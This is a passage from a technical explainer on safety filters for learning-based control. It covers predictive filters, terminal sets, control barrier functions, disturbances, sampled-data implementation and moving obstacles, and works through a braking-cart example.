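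A fifth step lets the cart use those 2 m to brake more gently at first. If its speed after the first step is v₁ and it then brakes as hard as it can, its speeds at the end of the five steps are v₁, v₁ − 2.5, v₁ − 5, v₁ − 7.5 and 0, and it travels 2v₁ − 5 metres. This must not exceed 12 m, so v₁ can be at most 8.5 m/s and the first action at most −3 m/s². More steps do not help, because the cart has already stopped.

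With five steps, the predictive filter would leave a proposal of −4 m/s² unchanged. In the same state, the barrier function with γ = 1 also allowed at most −4 m/s². The predictive filter has no decay rate, so it does not limit how quickly the cart uses up its margin, as long as the cart can still stop in time.

Executing −3 m/s² leaves the cart 7.375 m from the wall at 8.5 m/s. The only remaining plan is to brake at 5 m/s² for three steps and then at 2 m/s² for one. The filter carries out this plan whatever the agent now proposes, and the cart stops exactly at the wall.

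### Why a solution now means a solution at every later step

The filter is useful only if it can keep finding plans. The problem is recursively feasible if having a solution now guarantees that it will have one at every later step. This holds if the model is correct and the terminal set T is control-invariant. The proof constructs the next plan from the current one.

Suppose the filter has found the actions u₀, …, u_{N−1}, which lead through the states x₀, …, x_N, with x_N in T. It executes u₀. Since the model is correct, the system arrives at x₁. Now drop u₀ from the plan and append the action ū that the terminal controller would take at x_N. The new candidate is

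u₁, u₂, …, u_{N−1}, ū.

This candidate meets every condition of the new problem:

- It starts at x₁, which is now the current state.
- The states x₁ to x_{N−1} are allowed because they belonged to the old plan, and x_N is allowed because T contains only allowed states.
- The actions u₁ to u_{N−1} were within the limits before, and the terminal controller respects the limits too.
- The last state, F(x_N, ū), is in T, because the terminal controller keeps the system in T.

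The new problem therefore has at least one solution, and the same argument applies at every later step. Each state the system visits is the first state of some valid plan, so it is allowed. For the cart with a five-step horizon, the candidate plan after the first step is −5, −5, −5, −2 and 0 m/s², where the final zero comes from the terminal controller.

The guarantee again holds whatever the agent proposes, here because the proposal appears only in the cost. The candidate is needed only to guarantee that a feasible plan exists, so it doesn't have to be close to the new proposal. It also gives the solver a good starting point.

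The proof also implies that the states where the optimisation has a solution form a control-invariant set. Wabersich and colleagues call this an implicit safe set, because the designer doesn't have to write a formula for it. The filter therefore needs no barrier function, but checking whether a state is in the set requires solving the optimisation from that state.

### When the filter finds no solution

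Wabersich and Zeilinger allow a terminal set T that need not be control-invariant. They require only that a terminal controller keeps any system that starts in T in allowed states forever, even if the system later leaves T.

Their example is a pendulum that an agent learns to swing upright. Its angle must stay between −60 and 185 degrees, where 0 degrees is straight down. The terminal set contains every state in which the pendulum is within 30 degrees of straight down and moving at no more than 30 degrees per second. The terminal controller applies no torque. A pendulum that starts at the edge of this set swings through the bottom at well over 30 degrees per second and leaves the set, but friction slows it down and its angle never comes near the limits.

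With such a terminal set, the appended action ū may lead outside T, so the proof of recursive feasibility fails and a solvable problem can be followed by an unsolvable one. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore give the filter a fallback. At each time step, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Try to solve the problem with the full horizon N. If this succeeds, execute the first action of the plan.
2. If it fails and the last success was j steps ago, with j less than N, solve the problem with the shorter horizon N − j and execute the first action of that plan.
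3. If N or more steps have passed since the last success, let the terminal controller choose the action.

If the model is correct, step 2 always has a solution, because the unused part of the last full plan has N − j actions and ends in T. If the full problem stays unsolvable for N steps, the system reaches T and the terminal controller can take over. The algorithm tries the full horizon again at every step, so the shorter horizon restricts the agent only until a full plan exists.

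During the fallback, the filter still looks for the action closest to the proposal in step 2, so the agent keeps some influence over what the system does. Krasowski and colleagues describe a simpler version in which the filter replays the old plan until the full problem is solvable again or the system reaches the terminal set. Replaying a stored plan requires no computation, so it also works when a solution exists but the solver fails to find it in time. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists a fallback for failed optimisation among the things a safety filter needs besides a correct optimisation problem.

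In the pendulum simulation, the version of the filter that allows for model errors planned 20 steps of 0.05 seconds each. With this filter, the agent learned to swing the pendulum upright in eight attempts, or about 30 seconds of motion, without exceeding the angle limits. The same agent exceeded them when it ran unfiltered.

Both fallbacks assume that the system is at or near the state the old plan predicted. A strong disturbance can push it into a state where no plan satisfies the limits at any horizon. Wabersich and colleagues describe the usual remedy, softening the limits on states. A plan may then exceed a limit by some amount, called the slack, but the optimization penalizes the slack. If the penalty is steep enough, the slack stays at zero whenever a plan without violations exists, and the filter behaves as before.

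At 8 m and 10 m/s, the cart cannot avoid a collision. The original filter would return no action, but a softened filter with a steep penalty would brake fully, because full braking exceeds the limit by the smallest amount. However, softening does not guarantee that the slack will return to zero, so the system may stay outside the safe set.

### Does the guarantee end with the horizon?

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*, Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022) write that control barrier functions can guarantee safety for infinite time in static surroundings, while MPC keeps the system out of unsafe regions for a finite prediction horizon.

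This contrast does not hold for a filter whose plans must end in a control-invariant terminal set. Each plan covers only N steps, but recursive feasibility extends the guarantee to all later steps, even if N is small. Krasowski and colleagues include such a terminal set in their survey's formulation of MPC projection.

Without a terminal set, the filter can allow an action that makes a collision unavoidable. Suppose the cart's filter plans only two steps and requires only that the planned states be allowed. At 12 m from the wall and 10 m/s, it allows the proposed acceleration of +2 m/s². After the first step, the cart is 6.75 m from the wall at 11 m/s, and a step of full braking would leave it 1.875 m away at 8.5 m/s. Both states are allowed. But the cart needs 12.1 m to stop from 11 m/s, so it can't avoid the wall after the first step. The filter finds no allowed plan at the next step, but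 this is half a second too late to prevent the collision.

A longer horizon can hide the problem. With five steps and no terminal set, the filter would return −3 m/s² for the same proposal, the same result as with a terminal set, because the cart has time to stop within the plan. At higher speeds, five steps would not be enough. A designer who leaves out the terminal set therefore needs another way to show that the horizon is long enough for every state the system can reach.

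In *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, Jun and Joa (2026) test a filter without a terminal set on a simulated car that has to park among fixed obstacles. The agent proposes four manoeuvres, one for each parking position, and gives each a weight. The filter looks for the collision-free trajectory that is most likely under the weighted mixture, rather than the closest action.

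The car parked successfully in 98 of 100 scenarios with a 1-second horizon and in 99 of 100 with a 2-second horizon, and it never hit anything. A filter that followed only the highest-weighted manoeuvre failed in all 50 scenarios in which a wall blocked the favoured side. In the run that Jun and Joa illustrate, the car stopped safely near the wall and stayed there.

The absence of collisions is weak evidence about cars in general. In Jun and Joa's model, the car can stop from its top speed of 3 m/s in a single 0.1-second step, so there are hardly any allowed states in which a collision is already unavoidable. A real car takes longer to stop, so its filter would need a terminal set or a sufficiently long horizon.

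### Building a terminal set

The simplest terminal set is a resting state, such as a parked car or a hovering drone. It is easy to verify but can be very restrictive. With a four-step horizon, the cart at 10 m/s has to brake fully even if the wall is 100 m away, because no other plan stops it within two seconds.

A larger terminal set allows a shorter horizon. For the cart, the set could also include every state from which one more step of braking is enough to stop, which means v ≤ 2.5 and d ≥ 0.25v. This set is control-invariant because that step brings the cart to a standstill, which is also in the set. A three-step plan that ends in the larger set achieves as much as a four-step plan that ends at a standstill. At 12 m and 10 m/s, the three-step filter now executes −5 m/s² instead of finding no solution. Tearle and colleagues enlarged the terminal set because memory and processing time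 limited the horizon.

For more complicated systems, engineers usually start from a resting state or a steady motion and work outwards:

1. Approximate the dynamics near the steady motion by a linear model. Let z be the deviation from the steady motion.
2. Choose a linear feedback controller that brings z back towards zero. Under this controller, the deviation after one step is Az for some matrix A.
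3. Find a matrix P such that V(z) = zᵀPz is positive for every non-zero z and falls at every step.
4. Use the set of states with V(z) ≤ 1, which is an ellipsoid. Since V only falls, the system cannot leave it.
5. Choose P so that every state in the ellipsoid is allowed and the controller never exceeds the action limits there.

Step 3 requires that AᵀPA − P ≤ −Q for a chosen positive definite matrix Q, meaning that AᵀPA − P + Q is negative semidefinite. The function V then falls by at least zᵀQz per step. Designers choose Q large enough that this decrease offsets the error of the linear approximation.

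Tearle and colleagues apply this method to their miniature car. The steady motion is driving along the centre line at constant speed, which requires a different steering angle for each curvature of the track. They therefore impose the condition at 21 curvatures, from the tightest left turn to the tightest right turn, and look for one controller and one matrix P that work for all 21. They solve a convex optimisation in advance to find the ellipsoid with the largest volume.

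This calculation uses linear models, so Tearle and colleagues then tested the set on the full nonlinear model. They used a second optimisation to search for a state in the ellipsoid and a curvature in the range for which the controller would take the system outside the ellipsoid. They ran this search from 1,000 random starting points and found no such case. This is good evidence but not a proof, because the search is non-convex and could miss one. If they had found one, they could have shrunk the ellipsoid and tested again.

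Even with a perfect test, the guarantee would have a gap, because the set is invariant only while the curvature stays constant, and the track consists of segments with different curvatures. The steady motion changes abruptly when the car passes from one segment to the next, and the theory does not cover this change. Tearle and colleagues report that the controller handles these changes in practice. They also softened the track limits and the terminal condition so that the solver would always return an action. In the lap they show, the driver deliberately failed to steer around corners and swerved towards the wall, and the filter kept the car on the track.

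Wabersich and colleagues list other ways to obtain terminal sets. A system that repeats a movement can use a safe periodic orbit instead of a resting state. A discrete-time barrier function can supply the set directly, and planning then extends the region that the function already certifies. The filter can also enlarge its terminal set while it runs by using earlier backup plans, because the system can safely reach the original terminal set from every state on those plans.

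### Solving the problem in time

The filter has to find a whole plan before the next action is due. Wabersich and colleagues found that the predictive filter increased computation by several orders of magnitude on their simulated pendulum. They describe solving the problem reliably in real time as the method's central challenge.

Tearle and colleagues showed in 2021 that a predictive safety filter could run on a fast-moving physical system. Their filter planned 60 steps, or 0.75 seconds, ahead and did so 80 times a second on a laptop, which leaves 12.5 milliseconds per plan. To save time, they used real-time iteration, which performs only one round of calculation at each time step, whereas an ordinary solver of this type repeats the calculation until the solution settles (*L4acados*, 2024). The resulting plan is approximate and may not meet every condition exactly.

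Most recent timings come from ordinary MPC controllers, which handle similar constraints but minimize a different objective. *OCP-Based Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Quadrotor Trajectory Tracking* (2026) tested four solver set-ups in flight on a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. The controller had to produce a new plan every 20 milliseconds, and the fastest set-up took 0.31 milliseconds on average and 3.78 at most. The other three were between 3.4 and 5.8 times slower on average, but they also took less than 20 milliseconds in every case. These times don't include estimating the drone's state or transmitting commands.

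That extra time can make a controller miss its deadline. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) reports an experiment on a real robot whose MPC controller used learned safe sets and had to act every 10 milliseconds. The solver finished within 8.29 milliseconds in 99% of cases. The full cycle, which also included updating the target and checking the predicted states, finished within 11.2 milliseconds in 99% of cases, and only 92% of cycles met the deadline. The surrounding program was written in Python, and its developers expect a compiled version to be much faster.

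Small processors can also run MPC. *On Real-Time Feasibility of High-Rate MPC using an Active-Set Method on Nano-Quadcopters* (2026) describes flights of a 29-gram drone that ran its controller on an onboard 168 MHz microcontroller with 196 kilobytes of working memory. Planning with learned models can be much slower. The filter in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) predicts the system's motion with neural networks and reached at most 25 updates a second on a simulated pendulum.

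For a safety filter, the slowest solves matter more than the average. *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons* (2026) timed a quadrotor controller on an embedded board. The median solve took between 2.2 and 2.9 milliseconds, but one that ran to 4,000 iterations took about 119 milliseconds. The study suggests that solves take longer when the set of active constraints changes from one step to the next. In a safety filter, the set changes when the system approaches a limit, so the slow solves may come just when the filter has to intervene.

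Engineers commonly cap the number of solver iterations. According to the quadrotor study, its test of a cap does not show that capping iterations is harmless in general. If the solver reaches the cap without a valid plan, the filter can execute the next action of its stored backup plan, which is safe as long as the system has moved as the model predicted.

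## Do the guarantees survive model errors, noise and digital control?

Real systems never move exactly as their models predict. Brakes wear, sensors are slightly off, and a computer updates the action only at intervals. Both methods' guarantees can still hold if the designer knows how large these errors can get, but the filter then has to keep a larger safety margin.

### Disturbances and barrier functions

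Suppose a slope or a gust of wind adds an unknown acceleration w to the cart, of at most 0.5 m/s² in either direction. The margin h = d − v²/10 then changes at the rate

ḣ = −v − (v/5)(u + w).

The filter does not know w, so it has to assume the value that makes h fall fastest, which is 0.5. The barrier condition becomes

u ≤ 5(γh/v − 1) − 0.5.

At a gap of 12 m and a speed of 10 m/s with γ = 1, the largest permitted acceleration drops from −4 to −4.5 m/s².

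The general case works the same way. Let the disturbance w have a length of at most w̄ and enter the dynamics as D(x)w, and write t = ∇h·D for its effect on h. The product t·w can never be lower than −‖t‖w̄, so the filter subtracts that amount:

r + s·u − ‖t‖w̄ ≥ −α(h).

*Modified Control Barrier Function for Quadratic Program Based Control Design* (2025) gives this robust CBF condition. The new term depends only on the state, so the constraint is still linear in u and the projection is still a quadratic program. If the filter always meets the condition, the system stays in S under every disturbance within the bound.

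*Robust Control Barrier Function Design for High Relative Degree Systems* (2024) notes that a filter designed for the worst-case disturbance overrides the agent well before the state reaches the edge of the safe set, and even earlier as the assumed bound on the disturbance grows. If the filter can estimate the disturbance, for example from the known slope of the track, it can use that estimate instead of the worst case. *Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers* (2020) includes this variant.

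Action limits can also make the robust condition impossible to meet. At the edge of S, it requires 5.5 m/s² of braking, but the cart can brake at only 5 m/s². The designer has to start from a barrier that assumes weaker braking than the cart has, such as h = d − v²/9, which assumes 4.5 m/s². At 10 m/s, the cart must then stay at least 11.1 m from the wall instead of 10 m.

### Input-to-state safety

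A robust CBF guarantees nothing if the disturbance exceeds the assumed bound. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, instead limit how far the system can leave the safe set S, with a limit that grows with the disturbance.

An ordinary barrier condition is not enough to keep a system safe when a disturbance is added to its action. In the paper's example, a system with one state variable x must keep x ≤ 2, and an action of zero does this when there is no disturbance. But if x starts at 2 and a constant disturbance of 1 is added to the action, x grows without limit. With the controller u = −x², the same disturbance cannot push x beyond 2.25.

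The derivation takes two lines. Suppose the disturbance adds to the action, so that the machine executes u + w, and require

r + s·u ≥ −γh + ‖s‖²/ε

for some positive number ε. The true rate ḣ = r + s·u + s·w is then at least −γh + ‖s‖²/ε − ‖s‖‖w‖. Whatever the value of ‖s‖, the last two terms together are never below −ε‖w‖²/4, so h never falls below −εw̄²/(4γ) if it starts above that level.

For the cart at 12 m and 10 m/s with γ = 1, setting ε = 4 again limits the acceleration to −4.5 m/s². If the brakes could always meet the condition, h would stay above −0.25 m for disturbances up to 0.5 m/s², and above −1 m for disturbances up to 1 m/s². The filter can run without a known bound on the disturbance, but the designer needs one to work out how far S must lie inside the set of allowed states.

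A smaller ε gives a tighter guarantee but demands more of the actuators. Li, Chen and Dimarogonas (2026), in *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints*, work out how small it can be. If M is the largest value of s·u within the action limits, the condition has a solution exactly when

ε ≥ ‖s‖²/(r + α(h) + M),

provided that the denominator is positive. For the cart at 12 m, the denominator is −10 + 2 + 10 = 2, so ε must be at least 2. At the edge of S it is zero, and no finite ε works, so the cart again needs a barrier with braking in reserve.

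Li and colleagues let ε increase with h, which keeps the extra margin small when the system is far from danger. Their first example has the same dynamics as the cart, with the barrier d − v, disturbances up to 3 and an action limit of 15. Some choices of ε that met the theoretical safety condition required actions beyond the limit. To prevent this, they check a grid of sampled states in advance and use a linear program to choose parameters that meet both the safety condition and the action limit throughout the safe set.

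### Tubes and tightened constraints

A disturbance breaks a predictive safety filter's proof of recursive feasibility because the system does not end up where the old plan predicted. The usual remedy is to surround the planned states with a tube, a region that contains every state the disturbance could lead to. The filter then tightens the limits on the plan so that the whole tube obeys the original limits.

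Without corrections, the tube would keep growing. The designer therefore assumes a feedback controller that steers the system back towards the plan, and reserves part of the allowed action range for it.

Take the cart with half-second steps and a disturbance w of up to 0.5 m/s² that stays constant during each step. The cart may now reverse, since a disturbance can push it backwards. One step of disturbance leaves the cart w/2 m/s too fast and w/8 m too close to the wall. Changing the planned acceleration by −2w in the next step and by +w in the one after puts the cart exactly back on its plan. Adding up the worst cases gives these limits for the plan:

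| Step of the plan | Planned acceleration or braking | Planned gap at the start of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Current step | at most 5 m/s² | at least 0 m |
| Next step | at most 4 m/s² | at least 0.0625 m |
| All later steps | at most 3.5 m/s² | at least 0.125 m |

The old plan plus the corrections now always satisfies the limits at the next step. For example, the second planned action was at most 4 m/s² and the correction is at most 1 m/s², so their sum is within the current step's limit of 5 m/s². Recursive feasibility therefore holds for every disturbance within the bound, and the gap is never negative at the end of a step.

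The tightened filter also rejects more states. At 10 m/s, the cart now needs a gap of at least 12.125 m and a plan of six steps, although full braking would stop it within about 11.1 m even under the worst disturbance. The tightened filter has no solution at a gap of 12 m, where the original allowed −3 m/s².

The designer could calculate this table once because the cart's equations are linear, so a deviation from the plan evolves in the same way whatever the plan is. In a nonlinear system, the way a deviation evolves depends on the plan. For instance, the same small steering error takes a fast car further off course than a slow one. So the filter must either recompute the tube for every plan it considers or use a bound that covers all of them. Wabersich and colleagues list the complexity of robust design as one of the main drawbacks of predictive filters.

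Wabersich and Zeilinger use a bound that covers all plans. They assume that some feedback controller can bring any two nearby trajectories together, shrinking a measure of their squared distance by a factor ρ < 1 at each step. The filter never has to compute this controller, which only needs to exist. If each limit is scaled to 1, the limit i steps ahead becomes 1 − εᵢ, where

εᵢ = ε(1 − √ρ^i)/(1 − √ρ)

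and ε is now a number that reflects the size of the model error. Their pendulum used ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02, so the limits shrink by 38% by the end of the 20-step plan. With the same values, a plan of 58 steps would have no allowed states left at its end. Wabersich and Zeilinger chose these values by simulation, so the pendulum's safety rests partly on sampling.

### Learned models: a probability in place of a certainty

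A model learned from data can at best have a probabilistic error bound, such as "the error stays within this set with 95% probability". Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that, with a predictive filter, the system obeys all its limits at all times with at least the probability that the bound holds, provided the bound is small enough for the chosen tightening and the filter's first optimization problem has a solution.

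The error bound must hold at all time steps simultaneously. A bound that held at each step with 99% probability, independently of the others, would hold throughout 100 steps with only 37% probability. Wabersich and Zeilinger obtain a suitable bound by treating the model's unknown parameters as random but constant over time. If the true parameters lie in a given region with 95% probability, then with at least 95% probability the error bound derived from that region holds at every time step.

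The model's error is usually larger where there is little training data, so the filter keeps the backup plan in regions where the model is accurate. These regions grow as more data are collected, and in the pendulum simulation the filter then intervened less often.

*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* extends the approach to groups of five neural networks. Each network predicts the next state and the amount of random noise. The filter avoids regions where the networks disagree strongly, which indicates a lack of data. Elsewhere, it surrounds the plan with ellipsoids that provably contain every state the noise can lead to, if the networks are unbiased there and do not underestimate the noise. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, the ellipsoids contained the states reached in 100,000 runs.

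The experiments with learning agents used a simpler filter that lacks this guarantee. It had no feedback controller, did not account for the error from approximating the networks by linear models, and allowed violations of the limits but penalized them heavily. For the simulated drone, the tube covered only 40% of the predicted distribution. The filter still led to far fewer violations than an earlier neural-network filter, but did not eliminate them. On the cart, it failed to find a plan in 0.75% of steps, compared with 7.15% for the earlier filter. Solving the drone's optimization problem took 10 to 26 seconds per step, which is far too slow for flight.

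### When the filter does not know the exact state

Both theorems also assume that the filter receives the true state. Kolathaya and Ames mention lane-keeping systems in which small sensing errors were enough to take the vehicle past the limits of a narrow lane.

If the designer knows how large the measurement error can be, each measurement defines a set of possible states, and the filter must choose an action that satisfies the barrier condition for all of them. Suppose the cart measures a gap of 12 m, accurate to 0.3 m, and a speed of 10 m/s, accurate to 0.2 m/s. The worst case is a gap of 11.7 m at 10.2 m/s. With γ = 1, the largest permitted acceleration in that case is about −4.4 m/s², compared with −4 m/s² for the measured state.

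The filter can ignore possible states outside S, because the true state has been inside S all along. Full braking satisfies the cart's condition everywhere in S, so there is always one action that works for every remaining possible state. Other systems may have no such action. For example, a car close to a tree may have to steer left if it is slightly left of centre and right if slightly right of centre. If its sensors cannot distinguish the two cases, there may be no action that is safe in both.

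Checking every possible state separately is usually impossible, so the filter needs a bound. Suppose the true state is within a distance e of the estimate, r + α(h) changes by at most a times the change in state, and s by at most b times. It is then enough to require

r + s·u + α(h) ≥ (a + b‖u‖)e

at the estimated state. The set of permitted actions is still convex, but the term ‖u‖ gives it a curved boundary, so the problem is no longer a quadratic program.

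Input-to-state safety can also handle measurement error. If the filter's output changes by at most L times the change in state, a measurement error of e changes the action by at most L·e, which acts like a disturbance on the actuator. In a predictive filter, the tube must start as wide as the measurement error instead of at a single point. Each new measurement can also shift the estimate away from the plan, so the constraint tightening must cover these jumps too.

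### Holding an action between updates

The invariance theorem for CBFs assumes that the filter updates the action continuously. With γ = 5, a cart 12 m from the wall and moving toward it at 10 m/s may coast, because the condition gives u ≤ 5(5 × 2/10 − 1) = 0. A continuous filter would start braking an instant later. But if the computer holds this action for 0.5 seconds, the gap shrinks to 7 m and h falls to −3. Even with full braking from then on, the cart hits the wall at about 5.5 m/s.

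A smaller γ helps at 12 m but is not enough at 20 m. With γ = 2, the condition requires braking at 3 m/s² at 12 m, which leaves h at 0.15 m after half a second. At 20 m, it permits full acceleration. Half a second later, the cart is 14.4 m from the wall, moving at 12.5 m/s, and needs 15.6 m to stop.

The filter therefore needs a margin for what can happen between updates. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, derive several. For a step of length T, their least conservative closed formula requires

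ḣ ≥ −(β/T)h + Tη/2

at the start of the step. Here β is a number between 0 and 1, and η is the fastest rate at which ḣ itself can fall during the step. The last term covers the largest possible error from treating ḣ as constant, so h stays non-negative throughout the step. The constraint is linear in the action, which keeps the quadratic program.

Alternatively, the filter can enforce the discrete-time CBF condition: it predicts the next state and requires h there to be at least (1 − β) times its current value. The table compares the conditions for the cart at 12 m and 10 m/s, with β = 1 and half-second steps.

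| Condition | Largest acceleration | h after 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous-time, γ = 5 | 0 m/s² | −3 m |
| Continuous-time, γ = 2 | −3 m/s² | 0.15 m |
| Sampled-data, with margin | −4.25 m/s² | 1.33 m |
| Discrete-time | about −2.85 m/s² | 0 m |

The sampled-data margin is large here because the steps are long. For the cart, η = 10 m/s³, and the filter can keep finding solutions only if h stays at or above T²η/(2β) = 1.25 m. With steps of 0.1 seconds, this minimum falls to 5 cm. *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2023) combines such margins with protection against disturbances.

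The discrete-time condition is exact at the end of each step but usually not linear in the action, because h may be nonlinear in the next state, which depends on the action. For example, if h measures the squared distance from a round obstacle, the permitted next positions are those outside a circle, and they do not form a convex set. The condition also does not constrain the state between updates. This is harmless for the cart, whose h can only fall while it moves forwards, but another system could leave S and return within one step.

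If the designer can tolerate small violations, short time steps may be enough. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that a slightly larger set stays invariant if the state changes little enough between updates. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) instead builds the safe set from a backup controller that updates only at fixed intervals.

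### A filter that switches itself off

Even very short steps do not always help. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations*, examine states where s, the effect of the action on h, is at or near zero. There the barrier condition barely restricts the action, so the filter passes almost any proposal. A digital filter then holds that action for a whole step. At the next step it may have to correct sharply, which makes the action start to jump back and forth.

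In one simulation, the agent always proposed an action of −0.1. Although the filter updated every millisecond, its output swung between −3.20 and 2.04, and the system left the safe set.

Brunke and colleagues then tested a 33-gram quadrotor that could move only up and down. The agent proposed a thrust of 95% of the drone's weight, slightly too little to hover, and the filter, which updated every 0.167 seconds, had to keep the drone off the floor. The standard filter switched the thrust rapidly between 86% and 137% of the weight, and the drone left the safe set.

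They tried three remedies on the drone:

- **A penalty term.** The filter also minimises the distance to a known safe action, with a weight that grows as s approaches zero. The thrust now varied only between 0.16% below hovering and 2% above, and the drone stayed in the safe set.
- **A rotated safe set.** Rotating the set moves the states where s is zero to places where the agent's proposals do no harm. The drone neither chattered nor left the new set.
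- **Several flat constraints.** Brunke and colleagues replaced the ellipse with five linear barriers for which s is never zero. The drone briefly left this smaller set but stayed inside the original one.

Each remedy has a drawback. With the penalty term, the filter no longer executes the closest safe action, and the flat constraints excluded a large part of the original set. A rotated set may no longer be control-invariant, so the designer must verify it again. A follow-up paper, *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2024), combines several barriers so that the filter stays active, and derives how short the time steps must be to guarantee safety.

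Filters that switch to a safe controller at the last moment have a similar problem, because the system can cross the edge of the safe set between two updates. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) makes such a filter switch as soon as the worst possible action and disturbance could carry the system over the edge within one step. In simulations of a small car driving among four obstacles, with steps of 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, the original filter kept 5 to 11 of 100 runs free of collisions, while switching earlier kept 67 to 86 free of collisions.

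Borquez states a safety guarantee for the new filter, but the remaining collisions contradict it. The proof assumes that once the safe controller takes over, it can always keep the car out of states where a collision is unavoidable. This is true if the controller updates continuously, but here it too must hold each action for a whole time step. Numerical error may also have contributed, since the median collision went less far into the obstacle than the 2 cm spacing of the grid used to compute the safe set.

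Predictive filters plan in discrete steps, so their model already accounts for holding an action during each step. But they check the limits only at the planned states. With half-second steps, a vehicle moving at 10 m/s covers 5 m between checks, so a plan could pass through a one-metre obstacle undetected. The designer has to enlarge the obstacles or check the path between the planned states. Wabersich and colleagues also point out that the discrete-time model usually only approximates the true motion, and its error needs a margin like any other disturbance.

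The table lists what each version needs. Every version also requires a safe starting state and, unless stated otherwise, exact knowledge of the state.

| Method | What must be true | What the filter guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| CBF | Exact model, continuous updates | The system never leaves S |
| Robust CBF | Known bound on the disturbance, enough control authority to counter it, continuous updates | The system never leaves S |
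| Input-to-state safe CBF | Disturbance acts through the actuators, enough control authority, continuous updates | The system leaves S by at most an amount that depends on the disturbance |
| CBF with measurement error | Known bound on the error, one action that is safe for all possible states, exact model, continuous updates | The system never leaves S |
| Sampled-data CBF | Exact model, known bound on how fast ḣ can fall, enough control authority for the margin | The system never leaves S, even between updates |
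| Discrete-time CBF | Exact one-step model | The system is in S at every update |
| Predictive filter | Exact one-step model, control-invariant terminal set | The state is allowed at every update |
| Predictive filter with tightened limits | Known bound on the disturbance, a feedback controller that limits deviations, a terminal set that allows for them | The state is allowed at every update |
| Predictive filter with a learned model | As above, but the error bound holds at all times with probability p | The state is allowed at every update with probability at least p |

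## What can be guaranteed when obstacles move?

Every guarantee so far assumed that the allowed states stay the same. Suppose the wall rolls towards the cart at 1 m/s. With the cart 12 m away and moving at 10 m/s, the barrier for a fixed wall still gives h = 12 − 10²/10 = 2, which would leave 2 m to spare if the wall stood still. With the wall moving, the gap closes at 11 m/s. To escape, the cart has to brake and then reverse until it moves away as fast as the wall approaches, and in the meantime the gap shrinks by 11²/(2 × 5) = 12.1 m. The cart therefore can't avoid a collision, even with full braking and reversing. The wall reaches it after two seconds, just as it comes to a standstill.

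The predictive filter's terminal set also fails, because the set of states in which the cart stands still is no longer control-invariant. A cart that has stopped in front of a fixed wall can stay there forever, but this wall moves half a metre closer in every half-second step.

### Barriers that change with time

If a barrier depends on time as well as on the state, its rate of change gains a term:

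ḣ = ∂h/∂t + r + s·u.

The partial derivative ∂h/∂t is the rate at which h would change if the machine's own state stayed the same and only the obstacle moved. The barrier condition becomes

∂h/∂t + r + s·u ≥ −α(h).

The new term does not depend on the action, so the projection is still a quadratic program. Matias and Silvestre (2026) state the invariance theorem for this case in *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics*. The safe set S(t) now moves, and a system that starts in S(0) is in S(t) at every later time if the earlier conditions hold and the control law is also continuous in time. For α(h) = γh, the earlier proof applies unchanged because it uses only the total rate ḣ.

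Matias and Silvestre's definition places no limit on the size of the action, but the cart has such a limit. For the cart, ∂h/∂t = −1, and the condition becomes

u ≤ 5(γh/v − 1) − 5/v.

Correcting the condition for the wall's motion lowers the largest permitted acceleration at 12 m and 10 m/s, with γ = 1, from −4 to −4.5 m/s². The cart can brake that hard, but it will still crash. At h = 0 and the same speed, the condition requires −5.5 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver. Even under full braking, h falls at 1 m/s whatever the cart's forward speed, so with γ = 1 the condition has no solution once h is below 1. The corrected condition is right, but h = d − v²/10 is not a control barrier function for a moving wall.

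A valid barrier uses the closing speed q = v + 1 in place of v:

h = d − q²/10 while the gap is closing, and h = d otherwise.

Full braking now keeps h constant, as it did with the fixed wall. At 12 m and 10 m/s, h is −0.1, so the state is outside the safe set. At 15 m and the same speed, the filter with γ = 1 requires braking of at least 3.7 m/s², compared with 2.5 m/s² for a fixed wall. The guarantee also requires enough free track behind the cart for it to keep reversing.

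### What the designer must know about the obstacle

The new barrier assumes that the wall keeps a constant speed. If the wall can also accelerate towards the cart at up to 1 m/s², this affects the closing speed in the same way as a disturbance on the cart. In the worst case, the cart's 5 m/s² of braking reduces the closing speed at only 4 m/s², so the barrier becomes d − q²/8.

Sometimes a designer knows a limit on the obstacle's speed but not on its acceleration, as with a pedestrian, who can start walking almost instantly. If the wall never approaches faster than 3 m/s, the designer can use v + 3 in place of the closing speed. Full braking then keeps h from falling at any wall speed up to that limit, and the filter does not have to measure the wall's speed.

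| What is known about the wall | Barrier while the gap can close | Gap needed at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| It stands still | d − v²/10 | 10 m |
| It approaches at a constant 1 m/s | d − (v + 1)²/10 | 12.1 m |
| It approaches at 1 m/s now and can accelerate at up to 1 m/s² | d − (v + 1)²/8 | 15.1 m |
| It never approaches faster than 3 m/s | d − (v + 3)²/10 | 16.9 m |

Without a limit on either speed or acceleration, no gap is large enough.

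A barrier built on position alone needs similar information. If the designer starts from h = d and applies the high-order construction, the first derivative brings in the wall's speed and the second its acceleration a towards the cart. The constraint becomes

u ≤ γ₁γ₂d − (γ₁ + γ₂)q − a.

The filter must measure the obstacle's acceleration, a, or assume its worst value. If the robot's actions set its velocity rather than its acceleration, the filter needs only one derivative, so it only has to know the obstacle's velocity.

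Relative velocity also distinguishes approaching obstacles from receding ones. If the wall moves away at 10 m/s and the cart follows at 10 m/s, the closing speed is zero and the relative-velocity barrier requires no gap, while the fixed-wall barrier would still require 10 m. The smaller gap is safe only if the wall cannot stop abruptly.

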